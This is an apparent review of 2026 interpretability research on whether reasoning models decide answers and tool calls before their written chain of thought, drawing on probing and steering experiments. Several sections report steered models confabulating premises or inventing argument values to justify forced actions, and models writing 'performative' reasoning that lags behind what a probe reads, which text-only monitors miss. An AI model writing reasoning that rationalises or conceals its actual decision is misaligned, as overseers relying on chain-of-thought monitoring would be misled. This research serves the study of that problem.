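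Cox and colleagues tested whether the models needed their reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct runs, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and let the model answer. At most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, at 52%. An answer can stay the same in this test without having existed before the reasoning. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logic answers, although the probe at the colon reached only 0.690 on that task. The model most likely computed the answer afresh in the pass that wrote the letter.

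In a harsher version, GPT-5 made small edits to each chain of thought so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The models then changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms and 10% to 38% on social chemistry, although the probes were equally accurate on both. So a probe can predict an answer almost perfectly even when the text that follows could easily change that answer. The predictions hold in ordinary runs because the model seldom writes misleading text of this kind.

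### Steering the answer, and what happens to the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction influences the answer by steering with it at every token the model generated. They started from questions the model had answered correctly, pushed "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes", and raised the strength α in steps of 2 up to 20. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to w.

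The probe direction flipped more answers than the random vectors for every model and task. But at high strengths, the random vectors still flipped about half the answers, the rate expected from a model that is guessing on a two-way question. The gap between the probe direction and the random vectors was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors disturbed these larger models less.

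Cox and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether the reasoning that accompanied each flipped answer contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. Sometimes the steered model invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, it normally judged correctly that a sentence about Lionel Messi taking a free throw was implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

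In a random sample of 200 flipped runs, the judge found 47 with only confabulation, 40 with only a conclusion that did not follow from true premises, and 108 with both failures. A second round of judging gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Chains of thought with both failures, one of which contains the word "choyevness", became more frequent as the strength increased, which suggests general damage.

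Cox and colleagues argue that the flips are not just the model breaking down, because in the confabulations it has to reason competently to pick a falsehood that supports the required answer. This is convincing for the cases it covers. They also argue that the non-sequiturs show the model reaching its answer by a route that bypasses the written reasoning. This argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the steering vector is still present when the model writes its final answer, so it may only bias the choice of the last few tokens. They could have tested this by switching the steering off just before the answer, but they leave that to future work.

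### The decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked a similar question about tool calls instead of answers in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. A tool is a function that the software around a model can run for it, such as a weather lookup. The model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments in a fixed format.

The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). About 57% of the When2Call requests need a tool. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for a missing detail or explain that the available tools cannot help. The BFCL requests came from two parts of that benchmark, one with simple requests that a listed tool can fulfil and one with requests that no listed tool fits.

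Esakkiraja and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes to predict whether the model called a tool in a given run, with a separate probe for each of nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. At the earliest position, the best probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

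The AUC then fell to a low point about 5% of the way into the reasoning and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the start of reasoning introduces uncertainty. A probe could also lose accuracy there without any change in what the model is going to do. The token just before the reasoning is the same in every prompt, and the network must have processed the whole request by then. At the 5% point, the token differs from run to run and the hidden state is mostly used to produce the next word.

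The earliest probe and the one at the end of the reasoning made the same prediction more than 80% of the time, and the late prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly. Two unrelated probes that each predicted a call 57% of the time would agree in about 51% of cases, so the early probe is informative. In the remaining cases, fewer than 20%, either the early probe was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome. The second possibility would contradict the "already decided" account.

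### Flipped calls and the reasons given for them

For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference of averages between runs with a call and runs without one, using the hidden states just before the reasoning, and added it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The abstract puts the share of flipped decisions at 7% to 79%. At the strongest setting, on 100 held-out requests for each direction, the rates were:

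| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

They also steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, the difference between true and false in a set of logic problems. It flipped 0% of decisions in every model and benchmark. This is a more demanding control than random vectors because the direction carries real content unrelated to tools.

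In one run, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The early probe estimated a 0.16 probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play audio. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the request was about music, not volume, went over the function again, and then set the volume to 100.

Steering in the other direction made the model hesitate over a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The probe put the probability of a call at 0.9992, and without steering the model made the call after five sentences. With steering, its reasoning was 2.87 times as long and kept returning to whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and the model then asked the user for more information. Steering did not change the outcome for other requests. When asked about an application's name and version,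 where the probe's probability of a call was below one in a hundred million, the model still declined to call any tool, after mentioning an unrelated weather function.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. For calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category of 58 flipped cases and labelled 53 of them "confabulated support", meaning that the steered response made up facts, argument values or user wishes. For suppressed calls, they agreed on the category of 27 flipped cases, and in 18 of these the main change was longer and more hesitant deliberation. "Rationalisation" therefore describes the induced calls well but is a much less accurate description of the suppressed ones.

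Even for induced calls, the task almost guarantees the result, because most When2Call requests that don't need a tool either lack a required detail or come with no suitable function. A model that calls a tool anyway has to invent the missing detail or treat an unsuitable function as suitable. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction. The transcripts show that written reasoning can accommodate an action that an outside intervention pushed the model towards, though not how often unsteered reasoning works this way. A plausible chain of thought therefore isn't necessarily a reliable account of why a model acted.

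### A decision, or a property of the question?

Both studies leave open the possibility that the probes detect only whether a suitable tool is listed, not whether the model will call one. In the BFCL set, the requests that should not lead to a call are exactly those that none of the listed tools fit. If half of all requests came with a suitable tool, and a model called one in 95% of those cases and in 5% of the others, a probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was listed would predict the model's action with an AUC of 0.95.

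Neither study reports a text-only baseline, which is the obvious check. Cox and colleagues partly concede the point, since they doubt that any direction stands for "my answer is A" and suggest that their probes pick up general concepts such as plausibility or consistency in time. To see what a direction represents, they multiplied it by the output matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. The results were mixed. For anachronisms, the top tokens included "impossible", but for sports in Gemma 2 2B, the "no" direction gave "marriage" and "schools" as well as "unlikely". Cox and colleagues would call such a concept a pre-committed answer if an observer could infer the answer from it. By that definition, any feature of a question that reliably accompanies one answer would qualify.

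For anachronisms this may not matter much, since answering the question takes little more than recognising that an iPhone does not belong in 1945. For tools it matters a great deal, because whether a model needs a tool often doesn't match whether it calls one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the last prompt token to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools. The AUC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, about the same as for the tool-call probes. Yet those models called tools almost indiscriminately. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. An AUC above 0.9 at this position can therefore reflect the difficulty of a task even when the model's tool calls barely depend on it.

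Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained both kinds of probe on the same four models. One predicted whether a tool was necessary, defined as the model failing at least once in ten attempts without it. The other predicted whether the model would call one. Tool use did not match need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model. The probes could often read both need and action from the hidden states, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token. This supports Esakkiraja and colleagues, since it shows that hidden states can carry a signal for the action that is separate from the signal for the need. But in Cheng's set-up the next token determined whether a call would follow, so the action probe did not have to predict a decision made after reasoning.

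*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a text-only comparison for a related question, which tool a request needs. On BFCL, a small sentence encoder that saw only the request named the right tool 81% of the time, while readouts from the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models did so 53% to 74% of the time. Readouts also found the right tool in 61% to 82% of cases for Gemma and Llama base models (which have had no instruction training) that wrote the correct call at most 10% of the time. Being able to read the right tool from a model's hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model is about to call it.

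*Why2Speak*, the study of when to intervene and when to hold back, compares its probe with a baseline that uses only the text. Before Qwen3-8B wrote any reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the text baseline's was 0.631, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in either figure. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. The experimenters also fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately. In that version, the probe reached 0.997 at the prompt, against 0.621 for the text, a gap that indicates an early decision. There is no text baseline for the tool calls of Esakkiraja and colleagues, so the probe's results cannot distinguish an early decision from a prompt whose text already predicts the decision.

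### Does steering settle it?

Esakkiraja and colleagues regard steering as the causal evidence that a probe cannot supply, because adding a direction that merely accompanied certain questions should not change what the model does. The steering result rules out mere correlation, but it does not show whether the direction represents "call a tool" or "a suitable tool is available". If the model considers whether a suitable tool is available when deciding to call one, adding a direction for availability would also make it call more tools. The "Baby Shark" transcript, in which the volume control ends up serving as a play button, fits either interpretation.

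A larger problem is that in both studies the vector acts the whole time the model is writing, so the experiments do not test whether the state before the reasoning fixes the outcome. The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that it doesn't. Turning the reasoning off cut the flip rate on When2Call from 49% to 18% for suppressed calls and from 62% to 29% for induced ones. If the early state determined the action regardless of the reasoning, removing the reasoning should have made little difference. Much of the steering's effect seems to come through the reasoning, either through its content or through the hundreds of extra tokens at which the vector can act.

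In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the unsteered model had reasoned longer, on average, about the requests whose decisions flipped under steering than about the others. For suppressed calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the averages were 537 tokens for flipped requests and 208 for the rest. The requests that received longer reasoning were probably less clear-cut. Steering may then act like the misplaced cut-off in the yes-or-no experiments, by adding a constant to a margin, which changes the result mainly when the margin is already small.

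Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) obtained results that fit this account in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They built a steering direction from the probability of the special token that opens a tool call, measured in a single forward pass. When they applied the direction at a strength of −2, none of their five models called any tools. At +2, four models called a tool on every question and the fifth did so on 82%. The direction controls how readily a model calls tools, but that doesn't mean each decision existed before the reasoning.

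A direct test would alter the hidden state only at the last prompt token and then let the model reason undisturbed. Wu and colleagues made this kind of edit, and it switched the model to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs, while random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210. At the last layer, the edit did little more than raise the score of the tool's name. In the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches remained after they removed the part of the vector that pointed towards the tools' names. But their prompts had already opened the tool call, so the next token was the tool's name, and the experiment did not test whether the edit's effect lasts through reasoning.

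"Already decided" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs:

- The prompt makes one outcome nearly certain. Resampling tests this directly, and the near-perfect AUCs for anachronisms and social chemistry imply it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested it for refusals, by continuing the same partial reasoning several times.
- The pass over the prompt has already computed the outcome. A probe that clearly beats a text-only baseline would support this, and neither main study made the comparison.
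- The reasoning cannot change the outcome. The edited chains of thought refute this for anachronisms, where they overturned more than half of the answers.

The refusal experiments in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* suggest early commitment, since the continuations varied very little once the first 20% of the reasoning was in place. The paper adds that an early readout is not necessarily a failing, because some prompts are unambiguous. However, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that an answer can be decodable before the model's own output favours it. In other work, the outcome seems to form later. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) typically find a sharp point within the reasoning after which the answer no longer changes. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim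 and Jeon (2026) show that a probe may be reading the candidate the model is about to mention.

### Why steering failed on one reasoning model

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker than in the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped barely more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on the model's state before that reasoning. But steering did change the tool calls of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models, so training to reason cannot be the whole explanation.

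GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that they could read this model's tool calls before it wrote any reasoning, but they left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique. Chen and colleagues steered its tool calls, and those of a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, using the ordinary difference of averages. The architecture therefore does not itself prevent steering, although the comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues bypassed the reasoning in some runs.

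The steering strength may also have been wrong. The same α pushes some models harder than others, depending on the typical size of their hidden states. On BFCL, Esakkiraja and colleagues had to raise α to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B.

The tasks also differ. A question about a sentence that puts an iPhone at Iwo Jima has one defensible answer, and a model that reasons at length can work it out again at any point. Whether to make a tool call when a detail is missing is more a matter of inclination, which constant steering may shift more easily. This is a guess, because neither main study steered both kinds of decision in the same reasoning model.

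## Parity, paths and rhymes: how far ahead a hidden state can be read

Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction, either because the pass over the prompt had not computed the answer or because the answer varied between runs. Counting tasks can be used to distinguish these explanations. A model that writes out its count can be right almost every time, so its answer varies little between runs, but researchers do not detect that answer in the hidden states until the count is nearly over.

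### Why one pass struggles with parity

The parity task gives a model a string of digits and asks whether one chosen digit appears an even or an odd number of times. Take the string 7 1 7 7 4 and the digit 7. The parity starts at even and switches at every 7:

| Digit read | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity so far | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |

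The answer is odd, but swapping a 4 for a 7, or a 7 for a 4, at any position would make it even. If each digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 7, someone who has checked 99 of the 100 digits still has only a 50% chance of being right. Spotting the anachronism in a sentence that puts an iPhone at Iwo Jima is much easier, because the reader only needs to notice "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima".

A transformer can count the 7s without going digit by digit. An attention head can average over positions, so it could measure the fraction of digits that are 7s, and multiplying that by the length gives the count. Later layers would then have to convert the count to odd or even, an answer that changes each time the count rises by one. For strings of up to 100 digits, the answer changes 100 times, and the count must be exact. A large enough network can represent this function for any given length, so computing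 parity in one pass is possible in principle. But networks rarely learn it in training, and there is no reason to expect a solution for 50 digits to work for 500.

Following a path is hard for a different reason. Suppose a prompt lists arrows in jumbled order, such as v3 → v8 and v8 → v1, and the model must find where a chain of them leads. The tenth arrow depends on where the ninth one ended, so this is the problem of serial depth again, since one pass has only as many successive steps as the model has layers. The model could take fewer steps if one layer joined arrows into two-step jumps and the next joined those into four-step jumps. But the list of arrows can grow while the number of layers stays fixed.

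*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work showing that transformers of a fixed size lack the expressive power to solve many multi-step problems in one pass. According to this work, writing out intermediate steps lets them solve such problems and handle inputs longer than those they trained on. Each written token adds a pass, and the text stores the result of one pass for the next. A model that has written "third digit is 7, count is 2" only has to read the next digit and add one or zero to the count, which a single pass does easily.

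These theorems concern whole classes of problems and inputs of growing length, so researchers have to measure how much a particular model has computed by the end of a particular prompt.

### Twelve tasks under one lens

Xu and colleagues built a probe called Tele-Lens for this purpose. A small trained adapter converts a hidden state h into a new vector, and the model's own output matrix U turns that vector into a probability for every token:

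h̃ = GeLU(hA)B, and p = softmax(U·h̃)

A shrinks the vector to 256 numbers and B expands it again. GeLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. For a model with 3,584 entries per hidden state, A and B together have about 1.8 million weights, compared with 12.8 million for one full matrix. The GeLU step lets the adapter pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss, so if the adapter can't find the answer, that is stronger evidence that the hidden state doesn't contain it.

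They trained a separate adapter for each layer and each target. One target was the answer the model would eventually give. The others were the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. The twelve tasks fall into three groups:

- Explicit multi-step procedures: parity, finding whether two points lie on the same loop of arrows, and finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list.
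- Mathematics and logic problems: three mathematics sets, a set of long stories with a puzzle in them, and "zebra" puzzles about who lives in which house.
- Knowledge and reading: common-sense questions, two sets of exam questions, and questions about a text.

Every answer was one of 20 possible tokens, which meant turning the mathematics problems into multiple choice.

Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B as released and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they trained further on these same tasks by reinforcement learning. The trained model's reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. They regard the trained model as an upper bound on planning, since a model that has practised a task should be the most likely to work out the steps in advance.

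On parity, they read the hidden state just after the model had dealt with each of the last four digits. The table gives the probability that the adapter assigned to the right outcome, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the tasks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | not given | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

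After the second-to-last digit, the model has a nearly complete count in its own text and the remaining digit in the prompt. The adapter's prediction is still a guess at this point, even though the model needs only one lookup and at most one switch to finish.

Randomness can't explain this. The trained 7B model answered 98.3% of parity problems correctly, averaged over five runs, so someone who worked out the right answer would predict the model's answer 98.3% of the time. The prompt almost completely determines the outcome, but the hidden states do not contain it until the count ends. The models' immediate answers support this. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B got 46.8% of parity problems and 45.4% of loop problems right, where guessing gives 50%. With reasoning, it got 80.9% and 96.6%.

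Results on the loop task were similar to those on parity, and the adapter found the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. On mathematics and logic, confident readings also tended to come near the end.

On common-sense and exam questions, by contrast, the adapter's accuracy rose well above chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that, on almost every task, this early reading was less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, and further behind those it gave after reasoning. They conclude that the early signal comes from pattern matching on the question, not from a reasoning path worked out in advance.

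Even a rough signal can help decide when to cut reasoning short. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B wrote five tokens of reasoning and then answered immediately if the adapter was already confident. At a strict threshold, this skipped the rest of the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of general exam questions and no parity problems. Average accuracy across all twelve tasks fell by 0.03 points.

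A probe that predicts the length of a model's reasoning can easily appear to have found a plan. Early hidden states predicted this length well for parity and the sum task, but in those tasks the reasoning typically grows in proportion to the length of the input, which the model has just read. The prediction was unreliable on the loop task, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are.

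### Sub-results in arithmetic

Parity gives only one answer to look for, but arithmetic problems can also have intermediate values. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used problems in which all of these values are known, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to write its steps. The researchers trained a linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 problems whose sums had not appeared in training.

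For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy at any position before and during the written reasoning was:

| Value | Calculations needed | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, where the problem states B = 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| B, where B = 2 + 3 | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, where A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |

Only the value that needs no calculation is fully available before the model starts writing. The result of one addition is partly available, with probe accuracies from 28.9% to 67.4% across the nine models. The result of two additions, A, is almost entirely unavailable. For five of the nine models, the probe's accuracy on A was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that it had learned only to guess the most common digit.

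A model also doesn't seem to compute everything it could. Some problems included an extra equation, irrelevant to the question, whose variable could be found with a single addition. A probe for that variable never exceeded 44% accuracy, even during the reasoning.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching, replacing hidden states with those from a different problem and checking whether the output changed to that problem's answer. Patching the written steps changed the final answer, mostly when the patch covered the most recent step that contained the needed value. Patching the question had little effect. They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation. The set-up favours that result somewhat, because they kept the written steps fixed while they patched. If the text already reads "B = 5", changing the model's representation of the question can't alter that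 text. The experiment shows that the model takes the answer from its written steps, but not how far its state before the reasoning shapes those steps.

A model can also take extra steps without writing words, but the results of those steps can't always be decoded. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined a three-layer model trained to produce six hidden "thought" vectors in place of text. They could decode the intermediate results from those vectors when a problem had two or three steps, but with four or more steps they could reliably decode only the last one or two.

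### A plan or a rough guess

Nothing can be read ahead in the parity case, but where something can, the question is whether it amounts to a plan. Work on decoding upcoming tokens from a model's current hidden state goes back at least to Future Lens, a 2023 method by Pal and colleagues. They did not call what they found planning, though later researchers have used the word for similar results.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling a model's behaviour planning just because its later outputs can be read from a hidden state. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. First, the model must represent a later word or idea, and that representation must cause the model to produce it. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write intervening words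 that lead up to it. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the first condition holds. The second fails, because the model would write the next word, "is", even without representing Austin.

They tested the first condition on a result that other researchers had presented as planning. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. A small non-linear probe at the last prompt token predicted which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B. They then took a second prompt that had led to a different animal and copied its last-token hidden states, from all layers, into the first run. Fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the second animal,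 and most kept their original one.

Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that copying the states at one position can miss information that the model also holds elsewhere. They still doubt that the model was planning, because its sentences did nothing to prepare for the animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

A shorter-range task did meet both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes the profession. Qwen3-14B usually got "an" right, while the 0.6B and 1.7B versions always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen studied this with transcoders, separately trained networks that represent part of a model's computation as a long list of features. Most features are zero on any given input, and each tends to respond to one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before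 the article, two words before the profession, and removing them made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

### Rhymes

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead, because the last word of the second line has to match a sound from the first. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin (2026) describes them in *Planning or Improvisation?* and then tests the result on smaller models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The experimenters suppressed both features and added one for "green", trying each token position in turn. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break.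 In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen note that such interventions also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, which satisfies their second condition.

The experimenters found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. Outside researchers can't repeat the work on the same model because its weights are not public.

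Experiments on open models have mostly not found the same thing. Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line towards a different sound. In the 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial share given that the unsteered 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time. To test whether the new line led up to its ending, they removed the last word and had the steered model supply it, once after the line written under steering and once after the original line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. So the larger models pick a rhyme in advance, but that choice has little effect on the rest of the line.

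In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately what a probe can read from a hidden state and what the model uses, in three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the second line did. As a control, they probed ordinary text for the token eight places ahead, which is about the distance from the line break to the rhyme. That probe did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so reading that far ahead works only when the text constrains the later token.

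The next experiment replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line end in the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well throughout. Those two models take the rhyme from that word when they need it, even though a probe can read the rhyme from the line break. The 63% is a rough figure because it rests on five pairs of poems with 20 samples each, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

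The same distinction may explain a more optimistic result. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. According to Ma and Rui, that steering worked mostly at the last word of the first line. Steering can work there even if the model has not yet chosen a word for the second line.

Jacopin's own tests cover four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Steering changed the rhyme only at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the rhyme stayed the same and the word usually appeared at the start of the line. In one set of runs, it was the first word in 703 of 720 samples. Replacing the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260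 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation, which seems fair given how small these models are. But the 70-billion-weight Llama result makes size alone an unlikely explanation.

### Routes through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode an agent's whole sequence of moves through a maze, rather than the single distant word that a rhyme provides. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model that Cox and colleagues had found hard to steer. It saw a text map of a grid 7 to 15 squares wide, with walls and a goal, and moved one square at a time, up, down, left or right.

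The decoder read the hidden states of three formatting tokens, taken either at the end of the prompt or at the end of the reasoning, just before the first move. It predicted the next ten moves all at once. A decoder that predicted them one by one could have used its first prediction to infer the rest, so its success would have been weaker evidence about the agent. The score was the share of test runs in which the decoder predicted all of the first N moves correctly.

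The best decoder predicted the first move with 66.5% accuracy from hidden states after reasoning and 41.5% from those before it, against 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell quickly as the sequences got longer. From five moves on, the states before reasoning gave better predictions than those after, but the predictions from them were right for only 7.3% of five-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences.

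The agent's map of the grid changed in a similar way. Another probe, which predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, was right about 75% of the time before reasoning and 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the hidden states. At the end of the prompt, the model has just read the whole map, and its states hold a rough version that lets a decoder infer the general course of a route. By the end of the reasoning, the model only has to write one move, so its states carry more about that move and less about the rest of the grid.

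This explanation is plausible for the next move, where the difference is large, but the evidence for distant moves is weak. The test set had 300 runs, so 7.3% is about 22 runs and 3.8% is about 11, and a difference of a few runs could shift the point at which the two sets of states swap rank.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline for long sequences, since routes often continue in a straight line. Suppose the agent repeated its previous move 70% of the time. A decoder that predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy and then repeated it would get about 10% of five-move sequences right, which is more than the measured figure. Arghal and colleagues compare their decoder only with random guessing, so they can't rule out this kind of shortcut.

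The low scores are also partly due to the task. If the goal is three squares right and two squares down in an open grid, there are ten shortest routes. If the agent chose among them at random, no readout could predict the exact route more than 10% of the time. That limit does not apply to the first move after reasoning. By the time the model writes that move, it assigns it a probability close to 1, so the missing third of the accuracy must be due to the decoder or the positions it read.

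Finally, Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent used what they had decoded. They copied in hidden states from a run where the agent or the goal stood on a different square. Replacing a single layer at the formatting tokens did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the map tokens or at the token just before the move. The decoded route therefore meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions so far, and the agent may reread the map before each move.

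## Watching an answer form during long reasoning

In the parity experiments, no readout recovered the answer until the model had almost finished counting. But reasoning models also write pages about questions that need no counting, such as what a historical term means, and there the answer may be readable long before the model states it. Several studies from 2026 take a reading after every step of the chain of thought, and they often find the answer early. It is harder to show that the model has settled on that answer, because a probe may be detecting only the next option the model will mention.

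### Three ways to read an unfinished chain of thought

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Of these, 5,280 came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge exam that mainly tests recall, and 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. After each model had answered, the experimenters cut its chain of thought at successive points and tried to use the part before each cut to predict which letter the model had chosen.

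One predictor was an attention probe. A linear probe takes one hidden state, but an attention probe takes the hidden states at every position so far and learns which of them matter. In its simplest form, it learns a vector q, uses it to give each position a weight, and averages the hidden states with those weights:

a(j) = exp(q·h(j)) / Σ exp(q·h(k)), with the sum running over every position k so far

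c = Σ a(j)·h(j)

A linear classifier then turns the average c into a probability for each letter. Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on chain beginnings of random length so that they would work at any point in a chain. The label was the model's own final letter, whether or not it was correct.

Forced answering needs no training. The experimenters closed the reasoning at the cut, added the start of an answer in the required format and recorded the model's probabilities for the four letters. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the same procedure after every step, including step zero, and calls the series of answers an answer trajectory.

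The last predictor was a monitor, a second language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that was given only the text. It was instructed to infer which option the first model was leaning towards, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear indication.

### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final letter well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first, and all three predictors improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a chain of thought performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing without disclosing it.

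To put a number on this, they fitted a smooth curve to each predictor's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and averaged the difference in slope between the monitor and the other predictors:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
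| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 is the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy rise over a chain, not the share of questions on which the text and the hidden states disagreed. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 1 over a whole chain while the monitor's rises from 0.2 to 1. The slopes are 0.4 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.4. A low rate means that the two improve at similar speeds, even if the text lags behind the hidden states. If the monitor trailed the probe by 0.3 throughout, for example, the rate would be zero.

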